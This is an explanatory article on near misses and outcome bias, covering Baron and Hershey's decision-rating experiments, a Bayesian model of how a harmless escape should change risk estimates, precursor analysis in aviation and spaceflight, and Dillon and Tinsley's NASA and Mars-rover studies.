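# Near misses, outcome bias and the rise in risk-taking after narrow escapes

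## What a near miss is, and how outcomes colour judgments of decisions

A near miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but ended harmlessly because of luck. Suppose a storm brings down a rotten oak beside a house. The trunk falls across the lawn without hurting anyone or damaging anything, but it would have gone through the bedroom if the wind had come from the other side. The owner can conclude that the tree was a serious danger, or that the house came through a bad storm undamaged. Researchers in psychology and management have studied which of these lessons people draw and what they do next. Much of this work is by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University's business school.

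Dillon's *Close encounters*, written for general readers, defines a near miss by what the person involved expected: she must have had "a non-trivial expectation of experiencing disaster" and have escaped it through luck. Dillon's examples are a house that a random pattern of trees saves from a mudslide and a hurricane that weakens right before it hits a city. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) instead require that the event have a non-trivial probability of ending in disaster and that people escape the harm largely by chance, as when a terrorist's bomb fails to detonate. Suppose a homeowner sleeps through a storm in which an oak could have killed her. Because she expected nothing, only the second definition counts this as a near miss. That definition is safer to use, since people often learn of an escape only afterwards, if at all. Neither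 definition specifies how large "non-trivial" is, or how much of the escape must be due to luck.

### What falls outside the definition

In a false alarm, there was never any danger. During the 2014 Ebola scare, the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014) wrote about passengers whom airlines had removed from planes because they had flu-like symptoms and some connection with Africa. All of them had so far tested negative. If no one on board carried the virus, the other passengers could not have caught it, so this was not a near miss. Sandman also says that every nurse has seen plenty of breaches of infection control that led to no infection. Such a breach was a near miss if the patient carried something that it could have passed on.

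A warning and a false alarm look much the same to an onlooker, who sees a scare and then nothing. Sandman calls telling them apart "surprisingly difficult", both before an accident and after one. He guesses that safety professionals tend to see warnings where others see false alarms because the professionals already have a rough idea how often the behaviour in question ends badly, but he says he has found no study that tests this.

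An escape is also not a near miss if a barrier built for the purpose prevented the harm. If the owner had anchored the oak with a steel cable and the cable had held the trunk off the roof, the house would be just as intact. But she would have some reason to expect the same result next time, because the cable did what she installed it to do, whereas she has no reason to expect the wind to spare the house again. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) limit their subject in a footnote to "chance-dependent good outcomes", which leaves out last-minute heroic efforts to avert a crisis. The footnote does not mention engineered barriers, but the same reasoning excludes them. Real events often combine luck with deliberate protection. If the cable had frayed to its last strand before the wind dropped, both the cable and luck would have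 saved the house, and two careful people could classify the event differently.

The same footnote excludes cases in which chance produces a bad result, such as narrowly missing a flight. Gambling research uses "near miss" in roughly that sense. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses*, which reports experiments with a wheel of fortune, examines how "close but non-obtained outcomes" affect how lucky players feel and how they then bet. A player whose wheel stops one segment short of the prize has lost but almost won, whereas the owner of the oak almost suffered a catastrophe. Findings about one kind of near miss therefore do not necessarily apply to the other, even though they share a name.

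Safety bodies often use the term more broadly than Dillon and Tinsley do. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) counts any act or omission that could have harmed a patient but did not, whether because of chance, prevention or mitigation. By that definition, a wrong dose is a near miss whether a pharmacist catches it or the patient happens to tolerate it. The shipping classification society ABS offers several working definitions. One includes events that had some consequences but could reasonably have had much worse ones, and another includes any event that triggers an emergency response. In American nuclear power, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, people call a fault or error inside a plant a near miss when it raises the risk of core damage enough for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to send an inspection team. The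 Academy adds that nobody has defined the term quantitatively.

The engineers Gnoni, Marais and Saleh define a near miss by its place in the accident sequence, the chain that runs from a first abnormal event through increasingly hazardous states to the accident. An accident precursor is any such chain that stops before the accident, and a near miss is a precursor that stops close to the end, for whatever reason. The definition covers both a chain that a well-designed valve halts at the last step and one that halts there for no reason anybody can find. Anyone reading a count of near misses therefore needs to know which definition the collectors used, because a hundred accidents prevented by design and a hundred avoided by luck call for different conclusions.

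### Outcome bias

When luck decides how an event ends, the ending is a poor guide to how well people acted beforehand. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. As Lewis and Simmons (2020) summarise it in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, people judge wise decisions harshly when they end badly and unwise ones kindly when they end well. A near miss can therefore make an unwise decision look better than it was. Leaving a rotten oak standing is the same decision whichever way the tree falls, but people tend to judge the owner more kindly if it does no damage.

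Baron and Hershey (1988) ran the standard experiments, reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, with students at the University of Pennsylvania. They concede that outcomes are often fair evidence. A judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably suspect that a disaster followed from a bad decision, and they note that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Outcomes can also teach people about the odds in a run of similar decisions. Because taking outcomes into account is not in itself a bias, the experimenter has to give the judge everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities, and then vary only the outcome. Fixing the probabilities also separates outcome bias from hindsight bias, Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 finding that people who know how something ended overestimate how likely that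 ending looked beforehand.

In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other. Participants rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The gap was smaller when the patient made the decision himself, with averages of 1.00 when he lived and 0.75 when he died.

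Baron and Hershey repeated the comparison with other medical decisions and with bets for money. For the bets, they told participants to assume that the roulette wheel was fair and that there was no hidden information.

| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Scale | Average gap (good ending minus bad) | Share of pairs favouring the good / bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | −3 to 3 | 0.70 | 44.3% / 9.3% |
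| 2 | 41 | Surgery, physician decides | −30 to 30 | 4.97 | 49.1% / 16.0% (all of experiment 2) |
| 2 | 41 | Surgery, patient decides | −30 to 30 | 4.15 | as above |
| 2 | 41 | Whether to test for cancer | −30 to 30 | 3.50 | as above |
| 3 | 40 | Bets, by the result obtained | −30 to 30 | 9.91 | 60.0% / 11.9% |
| 3 | 40 | Bets, by the result of the option passed up | −30 to 30 | 5.03 | 46.5% / 13.2% |
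| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions | −30 to 30 | 2.90 | 31.0% / 12.6% |
| 4 | 25 | Physician's future competence | 0 to 100 | 3.41 | 26.7% / 11.3% |

The gaps are consistent and mostly modest, from about 3% of the scale for competence to about 17% for bets won or lost. The design probably shrank them, because each participant saw both versions of a case, some way apart, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

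In one of the rows on bets, a man takes a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated that choice at 15.1 if the bet would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. He gets $200 either way, so the ratings differed according to an outcome that did not affect him.

Participants do not seem to have been simply rating how things went instead of the decision. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight people in the first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still shown the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, yet all four had rated the successes higher. In the fourth experiment, the researchers dropped the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count. They also made it explicit that the physician who makes the decision never performs the procedure, so a death could not reflect on his skill in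 performing it. Participants still rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

It is less clear why outcome bias arises. A good outcome might draw attention to the arguments for the decision. Baron and Hershey found signs of this when physicians decided on surgery but none when patients did, and they say they cannot explain the difference. Some participants seemed to treat luck as a trait of the person. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

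The fifth experiment, with 111 students, made outcome and quality point in opposite directions. Participants imagined another student choosing a deck of cards on behalf of both of them, with $20 each if the next card was red. One deck held 26 red and 26 black cards; the other was a mystery deck of unknown composition. In one condition the student picks the mystery deck first and then switches to the ordinary one. If the first card was red, switching is a mistake, because a red card is a reason to think the mystery deck has more red in it. If the first card was black, switching is right. The student who loses has therefore decided better than the student who wins. Participants nonetheless warmed to the winner: 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and 1 less willing. After a loss the figures were 3 and 12. (About half of the participants did not budge in either case.)

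The first experiment had only twenty students, a small sample for a classic result, and a group led by Gilad Feldman at the University of Hong Kong has since repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports the replication, in which the group registered its predictions in advance and gave 692 people online the heart operation case, with each person seeing only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death, on the same scale from −3 to 3. The effect in standard deviations (Cohen's d) was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. These effects are well above the original 0.53 and 0.21, but the comparison is loose because the design changed. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists this as the only recorded attempt and marks it successful.

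Baron and Hershey's students mostly agreed that outcomes should not count, but participants in Feldman's replication mostly thought that they should. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 44 people answered below the midpoint. Those 44 still showed the bias (1.71 against 0.96), though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for d from 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the sample was therefore applying a standard that they endorsed, at least when asked just after using it. Whether that standard is a mistake depends on Baron and Hershey's argument that the outcome adds nothing once the odds are known, which looks sound for this case.

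A second limitation matters more for near misses. Neither the original first experiment nor the replication included people who read the case without learning how it ended. The gap could therefore come entirely from people judging more harshly after a death, whereas only kinder judgments after a success bear on lucky escapes. The card experiment provides a baseline, because participants stated their willingness before they heard anything about the other student. Across both orders of the decks, 18 of the 56 who read of wins became more willing and 1 became less willing. Of the 55 who read of losses, 5 became more willing and 20 less. Good luck seems to have raised people's opinion of the student, but the comparison is imperfect because participants learned the student's choices at the same time as the results.

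### Two claims that need separate evidence

Outcome bias is the claim that people rate a lucky decision-maker too kindly. It does not entail that people take more risk after a lucky escape, though people who write about near misses often confuse the two claims. The experimental form of the second claim is the near-miss effect, the finding that people who hear of a harmless near miss choose more risk afterwards than people who hear of none.

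The first concerns a verdict on a past decision, usually somebody else's, and the second concerns the judge's own next move. A neighbour can think the owner of the oak a fool and still feel, having watched the tree miss, that falling trees are not much of a threat, and so leave his own rotten ash standing. Another neighbour may think her perfectly sensible and have his ash felled the next morning. Baron and Hershey say plainly that their experiments did not address how people judge their own decisions, although they suspect that people grow "smug in their success". (Aiyer and colleagues describe the 1988 work as covering people's own decisions too. It did not: the patient in the story decides about his own heart, but the participant is still judging a stranger.)

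Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested the claims in separate studies, the first on ratings of a project manager and the later ones on what people chose to do next. They explain the choices by a drop in perceived risk, which is how dangerous the situation feels to the person deciding, and not by a kinder opinion of the manager. They distinguish perceived risk from statistical risk, the probability of harm calculated from data. In their summary for *Management Insights* (2008), they also describe a separate consequence for each claim. They say that organisations fail to hold managers to account for bad decisions that happened to end well, and that people who feel safer may choose options with a greater statistical risk.

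Dillon and Tinsley also distinguish two ways of seeing a near miss. They call it resilient when people see a disaster that did not happen, which makes the system look safe, and vulnerable when people see a disaster that almost happened, which makes the system look fragile. The terms describe how people interpret an event, so the oak on the lawn could be either.

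## How a harmless escape should change an estimate of risk

Someone who feels safer after a near miss is not necessarily mistaken. The oak on the lawn showed that trees in that garden can fall, but also that they can fall without hitting the house. Whether the owner should raise or lower their estimate of the risk depends on what they knew before the storm.

### A model with two probabilities

Suppose each mission in a space programme has a chance q of a dangerous fault, and each such fault has a chance r of destroying the craft. If nothing else can destroy the craft, the risk of loss per mission is q times r. For example, if a fault occurs on one mission in twenty and destroys the craft in half of those cases, the risk is 2.5%.

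The managers do not know q or r exactly, so they need a way to record a rough estimate of each and revise it. Statisticians often use a beta distribution for this. Beta(a, b) is a spread of possible values between 0 and 1 with an average of a/(a + b). It is equivalent to having seen the event a times in a + b trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. To revise it, the managers add 1 to a for each new trial in which the event occurs and 1 to b for each trial in which it does not.

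Suppose the managers start with Beta(1, 19) for q, as if they had seen one fault in twenty missions, and Beta(1, 1) for r, as if they had seen two faults, one of which destroyed a craft. The averages are 5% and 50%. Suppose also that the two beliefs are independent, meaning that learning the true value of q would not change what the managers think about r. They can then multiply the averages to get a 2.5% chance of losing the craft on a mission.

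If the next mission is clean, the distribution for q becomes Beta(1, 20), with an average of 1/21, or 4.8%. The managers learn nothing about r, because no fault occurred. The risk falls slightly, to 2.4%.

If a fault occurs and the craft survives, q moves to Beta(2, 19), with an average of 2/21, or 9.5%. The survival moves r to Beta(1, 2), with an average of 1/3. The product is 2/63, or 3.2%. The managers should be more worried than they were before launch, even though the craft came home. (Had the fault destroyed the craft, r would have risen to 2/3 and the risk to 6.3%.)

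Now suppose the managers have a much longer record of faults, so that q starts at Beta(100, 1900). The average is still 5% and the risk still 2.5%. One more fault barely changes an estimate based on a hundred, so the average of q rises only to 101/2001, still about 5%. The estimate of r falls from a half to a third as before, and the risk drops to 1.7%. These managers would be right to relax somewhat after the same near miss.

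The estimated risk rises instead, to 4.7%, if engineers have already tested what the fault does. With r at Beta(100, 100) and q back at Beta(1, 19), one more survival hardly changes the estimate of r, while the fault nearly doubles the estimate of q.

| What the managers knew | What then happened | Average q | Average r | Risk per mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little about q or r | Nothing yet | 5.0% | 50% | 2.5% |
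| Little about q or r | One clean mission | 4.8% | 50% | 2.4% |
| Little about q or r | One near miss | 9.5% | 33% | 3.2% |
| A lot about q | One near miss | 5.0% | 33% | 1.7% |
| A lot about r | One near miss | 9.5% | 50% | 4.7% |
| Little about q or r | 100 missions, 7 near misses | 6.7% | 11% | 0.7% |
| Little about q or r | 100 clean missions | 0.8% | 50% | 0.4% |

The last two rows cover a longer run of 100 missions. Seven faults in 100 missions take q from Beta(1, 19) to Beta(8, 112), with an average of 8/120, and seven survivals take r to Beta(1, 8), with an average of 1/9. The risk is then about 0.7%, less than a third of where it started, because 100 missions without a loss are a good deal of evidence. If all 100 missions had been clean, it would have been about 0.4%. Whether the near misses count as good or bad news therefore depends partly on whether the programme is compared with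 its own starting estimate or with a programme that had no faults.

In this model, a near miss is worse news than a clean mission exactly when the estimate of q is based on fewer faults than the estimate of r. Those numbers are 1 and 2 with the first set of beliefs, so the near miss is worse news, but 100 and 2 with the long record of faults, so it is better news. If both estimates come from the same set of faults, the numbers are equal and the estimated risk is losses divided by missions. A mission without a loss then lowers the estimate by the same amount whether or not a fault occurred.

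The result can depend heavily on how the managers express ignorance. Beta(1, 1) is one standard choice for someone who wants to assume as little as possible about r, but Winkler and colleagues point out that Beta(0.5, 0.5) is also common. It has the same average of 50% but shifts faster with evidence. If the managers had started from it, one survival would have cut their estimate of r to 25%, and the near miss would have lowered the estimated risk to 2.4% instead of raising it to 3.2%. The two results differ only because of a technical choice on which statisticians disagree. Winkler and colleagues recommend putting real information into the starting distribution, such as what engineers know about similar equipment. In a case as finely balanced as this one, managers with no such information cannot say with any confidence whether a single near miss should raise or lower their estimate of the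 risk.

A near miss should not change the managers' estimate at all if they already know the probability of failure and each mission is independent of the others. Someone who knows that a coin is fair does not revise the odds after it lands heads. Dillon and Tinsley's Mars rover experiment fits this case because it fixes the probability of failure. They considered whether participants might be revising that probability as the model describes, and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering it. If that is right, q and r cannot justify the extra risk these people took, because under the model a near miss justifies a change in behaviour only if it changes the estimate.

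### How little a run of successes proves

Managers who record only losses, and not faults, discard most of the information in the model. They are left with a run of successes, which is weak evidence that risk is low unless the run is very long.

Before the Challenger disaster, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If the chance of loss were p on every flight, the chance of such a run would be (1 − p)²⁴. At p = 5% this is 29%, so a craft that fails one time in twenty would quite often produce the same perfect record. The chance falls to 5% at p = 11.7%. This is the 95% upper bound on the loss rate, because any higher rate would produce 24 straight successes less than 5% of the time.

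A shortcut called the rule of three puts the bound at roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, which here gives 12.5%. The medical article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges every practising surgeon to learn the rule, so that surgeons do not assume a technique is safe because nobody has yet come to harm. It takes about 300 trials without a loss to bring the bound down to 1%, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%.

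Treating the bound as a best guess can badly overstate the risk. Winkler and colleagues describe a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first 167 patients to receive the new one had none. The rule of three allows a risk as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. But a doctor who had expected the new agent to resemble the old one, and had thought it 95% likely that the risk was below 0.75%, should now put the average risk at 0.022% and the upper bound at 0.11%. A short clean record can support a low estimate, but most of the support here comes from experience with the old agent, and a system without a close predecessor has no comparable evidence.

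Deliberately assuming the worst can also make a danger look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound for the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was under 2%. Using the average of a distribution based on the data and on medical advice, it was about 5%. The "conservative" estimate was lower because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result more likely to be an error. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should report the whole range of plausible values and leave caution to the decision stage.

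### Why organisations need near misses

An organisation that wants to learn from accidents alone usually has very few to learn from, and more would do too much harm. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies for learning from so little experience. One is to examine a rare event in more detail and from more points of view. The other is to simulate experience by working through events that nearly happened and histories that might have happened. March and colleagues caution that neither strategy guarantees valid knowledge or the organisation's survival, and that members of an organisation can all accept a false interpretation.

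Near misses are useful for both strategies. They are far more common than losses, so they give a better estimate of q. If a fault occurs on one mission in twenty and one fault in a hundred destroys the craft, the programme should expect about one loss in 2,000 missions. A hundred missions would probably include no losses but about five faults.

Michal Tamuz, one of the three, later compared how industries learn from near misses. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs for American nuclear power. The programme draws on the reports that plants must file about serious events and pools them nationally because any one plant has so few. In aviation, pilots, controllers and others send voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA manages. After an accident, the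 system's analysts search the database for earlier events under similar conditions.

These reports can reveal a danger before it appears in accident counts. The system's analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. That distance was evidently too short, and each near miss was a reason to expect worse. According to Tamuz, the information did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, who acted only after several accidents.

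Precursor analysis turns such events into estimates of accident risk. Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh published an approach to it in 1991. In *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, Bier and Yi (1995) start from the premise that precursor data can help produce accurate estimates where accidents are sparse, and use simulation to compare how well several of the available formulas do this. Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014), in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis*, propose a method that combines precursor data with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This type of analysis takes a starting distribution from data on many similar installations, then revises it using the record of one installation. That is one way to get the real information that Winkler and colleagues ask for.

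Analysts can sometimes estimate r without counting survivals. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell (2004) describes a study of maintenance data for a popular airliner. Rare maintenance errors sometimes caused the flaps and slats on the front edge of the wing to drop on one side in flight. This had never caused an accident, apparently because it had never happened at a critical moment. Her students calculated the chance that a drop would coincide with take-off, landing or bad weather, rather than taking the clean record as a sign that the aircraft tolerated the fault. The airline changed its maintenance procedure. When analysts can calculate r in this way, harmless drops at cruising height do little to lower it, and each one is mainly evidence that the fault occurs.

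Analysts also have to decide which event to count. After the loss of Challenger, Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck used the record of the shuttle's first 33 flights to study the tiles that protected it from heat on re-entry. Technicians had found a few tiles with very poor bonds, which a hit from debris might dislodge. The two researchers estimated that the risk of losing the shuttle because of its tiles was about 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA apparently found this too high, since flights had continued without tile losses, and had a contractor redo the analysis. The contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead of weakly bonded ones. Only one had been lost in 68 flights, without serious harm, so the calculated risk fell to 1 in 3,000. Then the shuttle lost two more tiles, and the estimate returned to about 1 in 1,000.

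Paté-Cornell, defending her own study, argues that the contractor picked an event too rare to support a reliable statistical estimate. She is right about that, since an estimate that triples after two events was already unreliable, but this does not show that 1 in 1,000 was correct.

### Where the model breaks down

The calculations above assume that q and r stay the same from one mission to the next. Past survivals are evidence about r only for craft, crews and weather like those of the past. Paté-Cornell learned that tile technicians were under pressure to finish quickly, and that at least one had spat into the glue to make it set faster, which might weaken the bond later. Flights with properly glued tiles provide little evidence about tiles glued like that. An estimate can also go out of date because managers act on it. If a low figure leads them to cut inspections, q may rise, and the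 record behind the figure will no longer describe the programme.

The values of q and r are usually not independent either. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) notes that a safety system's chance of failing is generally not the same in an accident as in normal operation, and that an analysis of precursors has to allow for such dependencies. Poor maintenance, for instance, can make faults both more common and more deadly. Suppose a programme is equally likely to be well run, with q at 1% and r at 10%, or badly run, with q at 9% and r at 90%. The averages are again 5% and 50%, but the risk is 4.1%, not the 2.5% it would be if q and r were independent, because the high values occur together. A fault multiplies the odds that the programme is badly run by nine, and surviving the fault divides them by nine, so in this example a near miss should leave the estimate at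 4.1%.

Unreported faults distort the estimates of both q and r. If engineers heard of only two of the seven near misses in the 100 missions above, they would put q at 2.5% instead of 6.7%, and r at 25% instead of 11%. These errors partly offset each other, so the estimated risk would be 0.6% instead of 0.7%. But the engineers would think faults were rarer and more often fatal than they are. If a heavier craft later raised r to 50%, they would calculate a risk of 1.3%, instead of the 3.3% they would get from the full record.

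Missing reports are also a practical problem. Tamuz describes air traffic controllers who did not report a near miss over La Guardia Airport in New York because it did not fit the formal definition of an operational error. She also warns that the number of voluntary reports varies with people's incentives to file them, so it does not reliably measure how often events occur.

Analysts can try to correct for underreporting. In a study of anaesthesia in Australia, Paté-Cornell's group had 80 reports of disconnected breathing circuits. They assumed these were 10% of the true number, which gave about 7 disconnections per 10,000 operations. If doctors in fact reported 20% of cases, the true frequency would be half that.

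Finally, a single r treats all faults as equally dangerous. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics publishes American figures on near midair collisions that separate cases in which only chance prevented a collision, cases in which a pilot's action probably prevented one, and cases in which the aircraft would probably have missed each other anyway. Pooling such cases can hide the ones that matter. Suppose 90% of faults are minor and never destroy the craft, while the other 10% are severe and always do. Then r is 10% overall, and the chance of seven harmless faults in a row is about 48%, but such a run is no evidence that severe faults are less dangerous. An engineer who can see that the latest fault is severe should put r at 100% for that fault, however many minor ones the programme has survived.

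## Experiments with NASA staff and students

Dillon and Tinsley predicted that people would count near misses as successes, feel safer as a result, and then take more risk. In their 2008 experiments, they tested the first prediction by asking participants to rate a project manager, and the other two by using a simulated Mars rover.

### Rating the project manager

Participants, including students, NASA employees and NASA contractors, read about a manager running a spacecraft project. The manager makes the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission ends in success, a near miss or failure depending on the craft's orientation to the sun, which is a matter of chance. Participants rated the manager similarly after a near miss and after a success, and both sets of ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

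The manager's decisions were the same in all three cases, yet the failure got a different rating from the near miss and the success. A reader who knew exactly how risky the decisions were, and who ignored the ending, would rate all three alike. A reader who was unsure of the risk could learn something from the fact that a dangerous problem arose, but could learn nothing more about the manager from the craft's orientation, and so would rate the near miss and the failure alike.

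Suppose half of all managers are careful, with a 5% chance of a dangerous fault on each mission, and half are careless, with a 20% chance. After a mission without a fault, the chance that the manager is careless falls from 50% to 46%. After a fault, it rises to 80%, whether or not the craft happens to be facing the right way, so a near miss should count against the manager as much as a failure.

| How the reader judges | Success | Near miss | Failure |
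|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds and ignores the ending | Same | Same | Same |
| Learns from the fault and ignores the luck | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Goes by the ending | Higher | Higher | Lower |

The ratings fit the last row. The telling comparison is between the near miss and the failure, because only luck separates them.

The ratings were similar but not necessarily equal, since participants may have marked the manager down for the near miss by too little for the test to detect. Some may also have believed that managers should answer for results, as most people in the Feldman group's replication of Baron and Hershey did. That is a defensible way to assign blame, but an organisation that follows it will ignore bad decisions until one causes a loss. Dillon and Tinsley describe this as a lost chance for both the manager and the organisation to learn.

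The NASA participants showed the same pattern as the students, so inexperience does not seem to explain the result. But they judged a stranger's project from a short written case. Staff reviewing a real mission would have engineering data and colleagues to argue with, and the experiment did not measure how much difference those would make.

### Choosing for the rover

In the second set of studies, participants made the risky choice themselves. They operated a simulated Mars rover, and the riskier option exposed it to possible wheel failure. Dillon and Tinsley's *Electronic Companion* (2008) to the article shows some of the screens. Participants entered the rover's operations for each day on a main screen, which also had buttons to call up information. One screen gave estimates of wheel damage, and another explained the payoffs to students.

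In the experiment the *Companion* labels Experiment 2, both groups saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a final paragraph with the near-miss information. That group was more inclined to choose the riskier alternative.

One group in this experiment was not told of any near miss, which provided a baseline that Baron and Hershey's surgery case lacked. Reading the extra paragraph about the near miss made people more willing to take the risk.

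The participants only read about the near misses, and an operator who has just watched a rover escape from a dust drift may react differently. The stakes were also much lower than in a real mission, since nobody could lose a rover or a career. It is hard to guess how higher stakes would affect the result, because people might study the failure data more carefully or might be keener to find a reason to carry on.

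### Did people feel safer, or did they revise the odds?

Dillon and Tinsley conclude that people took more risk because they felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley also considered other explanations, including Bayesian updating, the kind of revision the two-probability model describes.

The difference matters because updating could make the riskier choice reasonable. In an invented example, a participant reads that the wheels fail on 20% of risky drives, and then that the rover has survived three such drives. If she treats the 20% as a rough guess, worth about five drives of experience, the beta calculation from the previous section lowers her estimate to 12.5%. If she thinks it rests on 200 drives, her estimate falls only to 19.7%.

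Suppose she gains one point for a completed drive, loses five for a broken wheel and gets nothing for staying put. She should drive if the chance of failure is below one in six, or about 16.7%. Before reading about the near misses, she should stay put whether she takes the 20% as a rough guess or a solid figure. Afterwards, she should drive only if she took it as a rough guess. So although more people chose the risk after reading about near misses, they did not necessarily reason badly.

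To separate the two explanations, researchers also need to know what participants believed about the odds, which is hard to measure when the experiment has just told them the odds. Participants asked for the probability of failure may repeat the figure from the screen even if they no longer believe it. They have no such figure to repeat when asked how dangerous the drive feels. If felt risk drops while the stated probability stays the same, participants could be feeling safer without having changed their estimate of the odds, as Dillon and Tinsley think, or they could have lowered their estimate and shown it only in their answers about feelings.

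If many participants were nearly indifferent, a fall of two or three percentage points in their estimates could also change many choices and still be hard to detect in the average. Dillon and Tinsley's wording ("not necessarily") is suitably cautious. Their results make it unlikely that updating explains everyone's behaviour, but they do not rule it out for some participants.

Participants may also have taken the extra paragraph as a hint, since people usually assume that they are told things for a reason. If the instructions give a failure rate and then add that the rover has survived before, a participant could reasonably suspect that the rate is too high for this rover. The participant would still be updating, but on the experimenter's decision to mention the escapes. Researchers could test this by telling participants that a computer had picked the extra facts at random.

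Giving the paragraph to only one group is a good test of whether it changes people's choices. It is weaker evidence that the change came from a feeling of safety, because the researchers varied the paragraph and not the feeling. People sometimes decide first and then describe the danger in a way that fits the decision. Dillon and Tinsley's view that the feeling came before the choice is still plausible, and probably the more natural reading.

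Dillon and Tinsley suggest that felt risk and calculated risk can differ because they come from two kinds of thinking. Associative processing links a situation to others that resemble it, so a drive like three earlier drives that went well feels safe. Rule-based processing applies explicit steps, such as reading a failure rate and multiplying it by a cost. The stated probability would enter through rule-based processing and the memory of the escapes through associative processing, so a person could sincerely say "20%" and still feel safe. Dillon and Tinsley present this as speculation. It fits their results, but so would any explanation in which people can know a number without acting on it.

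### Neglect of the base rate

Samuel Kirshner proposed base-rate neglect as a more specific explanation. This is the tendency to give too little weight to how often something happens in general (the base rate) when there is vivid information about the case at hand. For the rover, the base rate is the general failure rate, and the case information is the earlier escapes.

Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, linked the effect of near misses on risk-taking to how abstractly people are thinking. According to construal level theory, people can think about the same event concretely, in terms of its particular details, or abstractly, in terms of its general features, and they tend to think more abstractly about events that are distant in time. Kirshner reasoned that concrete thinking would draw attention to the details of the escape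 and away from the base rate, and so make a near miss more reassuring.

Kirshner ran four studies. In the first, people who thought more abstractly tended to give a harsher judgment of a project manager who was responsible for a near miss. This was only a correlation, and abstract thinkers might be stricter judges for some other reason. In the second study he therefore primed participants, nudging them to think either abstractly or concretely before they rated the manager. Those in the concrete group gave higher ratings.

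The third study examined personal decisions about natural disasters, and Kirshner reports evidence that base-rate neglect was the mechanism. In the fourth, he varied how recent the near-miss information was and found that this also affected decisions. If the theory is right, a recent escape should reassure people more than an old one, even though the memory is fresher.

Kirshner's work is useful independent support for the original pair's findings, but it does not repeat their experiments. The first two studies show that the way people think changes their opinion of a manager after a near miss, but they do not show that people rate a near miss like a success. The second study also depends on priming, a technique whose results other psychologists have often failed to reproduce. The third and fourth studies are closer to the near-miss effect because they concern what people decide to do.

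The two accounts predict the same thing in the rover experiment, but varying the stated failure rate should distinguish them. Some participants could read that the wheels fail on 10% of risky drives, and others that they fail on 40%. If people who hear of near misses neglect the base rate, their choices should differ less between the two rates than the choices of people who hear of none. If they just feel safer, they should take more risk at both rates, but the higher rate should still deter many of them. The distinction matters in practice because stating the odds more clearly might help people who feel too safe but still respond to numbers, but would do little for people who ignore them.

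### Pilots judging other pilots

Walmsley and Gilbey (2019), in *Understanding the past*, ran an aviation study much like the one on the project manager. It concerned pilots who fly by sight and stray into cloud or poor visibility, which is often fatal. According to Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, they gave 142 pilots several fictional accounts of someone without an instrument rating who takes off in questionable weather. Each account had three versions that began the same way. In one the flight was uneventful, in another the pilot flew into poor visibility but managed to turn round and get out, and in the third the pilot flew into it and crashed.

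The participants rated the pilots in the stories on their decision-making and how much risk they had taken. They judged that pilots who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk than pilots who had an uneventful flight. They rated pilots who had a close call much like those who had an uneventful flight.

A different research group found the same pattern as in the spacecraft study, among people from another profession. This result is weaker evidence of bias, however, because the close call did not depend on luck alone. The pilot who got out had turned the aircraft round safely, and participants could reasonably give her some credit for that when rating her decisions. The ratings of risk are harder to justify in this way, at least if participants were thinking of the decision to take off. Walmsley says only that a close call "may" need considerably more luck than an uneventful flight.

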